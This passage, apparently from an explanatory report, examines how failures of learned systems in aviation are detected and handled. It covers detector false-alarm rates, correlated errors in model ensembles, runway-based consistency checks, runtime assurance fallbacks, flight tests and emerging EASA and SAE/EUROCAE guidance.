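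*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports that a detector for damaged drone propeller blades raised many more false alarms when it was made sensitive enough to find more of the damage. The table converts the false alarm rates of this detector and the runway detector into false alarms per hour, using check intervals assumed for illustration.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Per hour at one check a second | Per hour at one check a minute |
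|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images, OOD | 15.0% of all images | 540 | 9 |
| Drone blades, finding 80% of damage | 20.4% | 734 | 12 |
| Drone blades, finding 90% | 46.0% | 1,656 | 28 |
| Drone blades, finding 95% | 69.4% | 2,498 | 42 |

The drone paper describes 20.4% as acceptable because a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm. That may be true if an alarm leads to an inspection after landing, but not if each alarm makes the drone land immediately.

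A detector that checks every second would need a false-alarm rate of one in 3.6 million to trigger an unnecessary fallback only once in 1,000 hours. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less here than it does with airspeed readings, because consecutive images are nearly identical and whatever made one look unusual will probably affect the next. If the runway detector's false alarms were independent, waiting for five in a row would reduce unnecessary fallbacks from 540 an hour to about one every four hours, but the real improvement would be much smaller.

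The problem is worse when faults are rare. If a fault occurs once every 100 hours, a detector that checks every second with a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 3,600 false alarms for each fault, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

### Why several models can share one mistake

Taking a majority vote among several learned models can make up for the unreliability of each one, but only if they don't all fail on the same inputs in the same way. Three models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If their errors are identical, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single model.

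Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

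The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, far more than independent errors would produce. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on them. The experiment shows that multiplying the programs' separate failure rates greatly overstates the benefit of voting, but it does not show that voting is useless.

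A shared specification can have the same effect, as it did in the A330's two flight control channels on Qantas 72.

Learned models have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. The best recent measurements come from large language models, which are easy to compare on thousands of questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing the most accurate models for an ensemble may therefore reduce its diversity.

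*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, by 32% if the correlation is 0.2, and by only 8% if it is 0.77. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the link between accuracy and correlation gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

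Voting can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and nobody knows for certain in advance which model will be best. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and takes this as a sign that the models' answers contain more information than the vote reveals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses on a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

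Like the frozen vanes, the results from multiple-choice questions are a reason to be cautious about agreement, although those results do not give an error rate for a network in an aircraft. An ensemble is more useful for raising an alarm when its members disagree than for proving an answer right when they agree.

### A consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation

A different measurement is a better source of independence. Satellite navigation receivers use a form of this called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all the signals fit one position, and a large mismatch suggests that at least one signal is wrong.

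*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts that method to a neural network. The network predicts where several points on a runway appear in a camera image. Correct predictions should all fit a single aircraft position. The system calculates how badly they fit and compares the result with the spread that ordinary errors would produce.

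The researchers tested this by shifting the predicted far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The resulting mismatches were clearly separate from those for normal predictions.

The points still come from one image and one network. If the network moves them all in a way that fits another plausible aircraft position, they will agree with one another and the check will pass. Like voting, the method is good at finding a prediction that conflicts with the rest, but it can miss errors that are consistent with one another.

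### Runtime assurance: the reaction to a bad output

In runtime assurance, a monitor supervises a complex or learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one before the aircraft gets into danger. The standards body ASTM describes this design in F3269-21. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) presents runtime assurance as another route to certification when engineers cannot prove in advance that a complex function is safe.

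Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, and the aircraft may stray no more than 8 metres from the centreline. The fallback only brakes, at 2 m/s². The monitor gets the aircraft's position from another sensor.

1. The network makes an error, and the aircraft begins to drift away from the centreline at an angle of 10°.
2. The monitor takes half a second to respond, during which the aircraft moves 0.9 metres sideways.
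3. Braking takes another 25 metres, which adds 4.3 metres of sideways movement.
4. The system therefore needs a recovery margin of 5.2 metres, and has to switch before the aircraft is 2.8 metres from the centreline.

If the monitor switched at 4 metres, the aircraft would stop 9.2 metres from the centreline, outside the safe area, even though the monitor and the brakes had both worked. At twice the speed, braking would take 100 metres and no switching threshold would be early enough, so the designers would have to limit the speed instead.

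The system also needs a rule for switching back to the network. If the network could resume control at 2.7 metres, a tiny further drift would trigger the fallback again. A better rule might let it resume only when the aircraft has been within 1 metre of the centreline for ten seconds and the camera images have passed their checks. After a second failure, the system could keep the network off until someone has inspected it. The A350 and A330 differ in this same choice between recovery and latching.

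Torens and colleagues describe two research systems of this type for taxiing aircraft. In TaxiNet, a learned controller follows the centreline while separate position and inertial sensors help detect large deviations. In the other system, a monitor can switch to a different neural network or to a conventional controller.

### Flight tests and simulations

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center flew a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched camera images for people on the landing pad, and if it found any, the drone had to abandon the landing. The researchers used puppets instead of real people.

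| Condition | Limits for the drone | Limits for the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The drone could therefore be flying safely while its detector was outside its intended conditions. At 12 m/s, for example, the aircraft would be working normally, but it should not rely on the network to confirm that the landing pad is empty. The researchers concluded that monitoring these limits could support both performance and safety. Every landing also passes through the last 20 metres, where the detector is outside its limits, so the system has to determine whether the pad is empty before then or check it another way.

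Recovering from a problem can be harder than detecting it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counted 30 failures in automated driving tests in which the fallback switched on but could not recover, and nine in which the monitor missed the problem or detected it late. Dense traffic and tight routes left the fallback too little room. A more sensitive detector would help only if it gave the fallback enough extra time.

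A human also needs time to act on a warning. The flight-test monitor described earlier gave a quarter of a second's notice. An automatic fallback could use that, but it is too short even for a pilot who reacts within a second, as the captain of Qantas 72 did.

NASA and Boeing tried a learned system that adapts to a fault instead of giving up control. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009 and used a modified F-15B fighter. In the second phase, a neural network kept learning during flight.

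With simulated structural damage, the network noticeably improved pitch control. With control surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. Later changes to the network helped, but concerns remained that it could behave unpredictably in unexpected flight conditions and faults. A network that adapts can cope with a fault nobody planned for, but it is much harder to test because it changes in flight, after engineers have tested it on the ground.

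### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation has detailed draft guidance on learned systems but few settled requirements. Europe's main reference is Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper, published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them. According to Torens and colleagues, its objectives include monitoring both the operational design domain and out-of-distribution inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* adds a third monitoring target from EASA's guidance, the model's internal representation of the situation, and says monitors for it are still missing.

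The guidance mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance gives only limited help in turning assumptions about an aircraft's operation into requirements for a neural network.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Assistance to people and human–AI cooperation |
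| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments awaited | General rules on AI trustworthiness |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Development of aircraft and air traffic systems with machine learning |

Proposed Issue 03 matters most for degraded operation because it extends to systems whose human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Such a system cannot respond to a bad input by disconnecting and handing control to a pilot.

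The binding rules will take longer. NPA 2025-07, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act, sets out general specifications. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that a second proposal will apply them to specific areas of aviation.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that month, EASA (2026) suggested questions to ask developers, including how a system detects and manages drifting data and unexpected behaviour, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions. Regulators should also ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong, because putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The assumptions about crews on the A330 and the 737 MAX were weak on this point. The paper does not set a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum time for a human to take over.

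The industry standard is narrower, as its first issue is limited to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft. This excludes a network that adapts in flight, like the one on the F-15B. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes one of the standard's foundations, a method for sorting possible inputs into categories, working out how each could affect the aircraft and choosing a safeguard.

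The planned publication date has slipped from June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The draft standard also excludes functions that need more than development assurance level C, the level aviation normally assigns to a "major" failure. A learned system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic would therefore not qualify. This limit is sensible, but it depends on rating severity correctly. The "major" ratings on the A330 and the 737 MAX relied on optimistic assumptions about pilots, and the same assumptions could allow a learned function that should be excluded. The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report.

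### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft can check its airspeed against weight and angle of attack because a known equation relates them. Learned perception often has no equivalent check. If a network classifies a landing pad as empty, altitude and speed readings cannot confirm it. Dario and colleagues point out that conventional safety monitors rely on redundant sources of observation, and that complex vision tasks may have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

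Developers can sometimes add a second sensor, such as radar or an infrared camera, that would fail in different conditions from an ordinary camera. But a landing system meant for use when satellite navigation is unavailable cannot rely on it as a permanent cross-check.

A simpler safe controller may not exist either. An aircraft in flight can't stop as the taxiing aircraft can. It can abandon a landing and climb away, but this works as a fallback only if it has enough fuel and somewhere else to land. Engineers also tend to choose learned systems for tasks they can't describe in hand-written rules. If only the neural network can find the runway, a fallback controller that needs the runway's position still depends on the network.

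Some researchers want another learned model to choose the fallback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one system that uses large general-purpose models to plan a safe way out for a robot, and another that compares the situation with past experience and then selects a response. These systems could handle cases that a fixed rule would not cover, but the fallback would no longer be the simple, verified part of the system, and it might fail on the same unusual inputs as the model it replaces. The survey also describes a more conservative design, which calculates the states a vehicle could soon reach and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous.

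The last difference is what counts as an anomaly. The A330's 30-knot monitor relies on a physical limit to how fast an airliner can slow down. Images have few such limits, so an OOD detector can only measure whether an input is unusual, and an unusual image may be accurate. In the heaviest simulated fog, the runway network still gave correct results for about 71% of the images, but the detector rejected 94% of those results.

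On Air France 447, the aircraft's systems rejected genuine angle-of-attack readings because the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. An anomaly detector trained mainly on normal flights could make the same error in a real emergency, because genuine readings would look unlike its training data.
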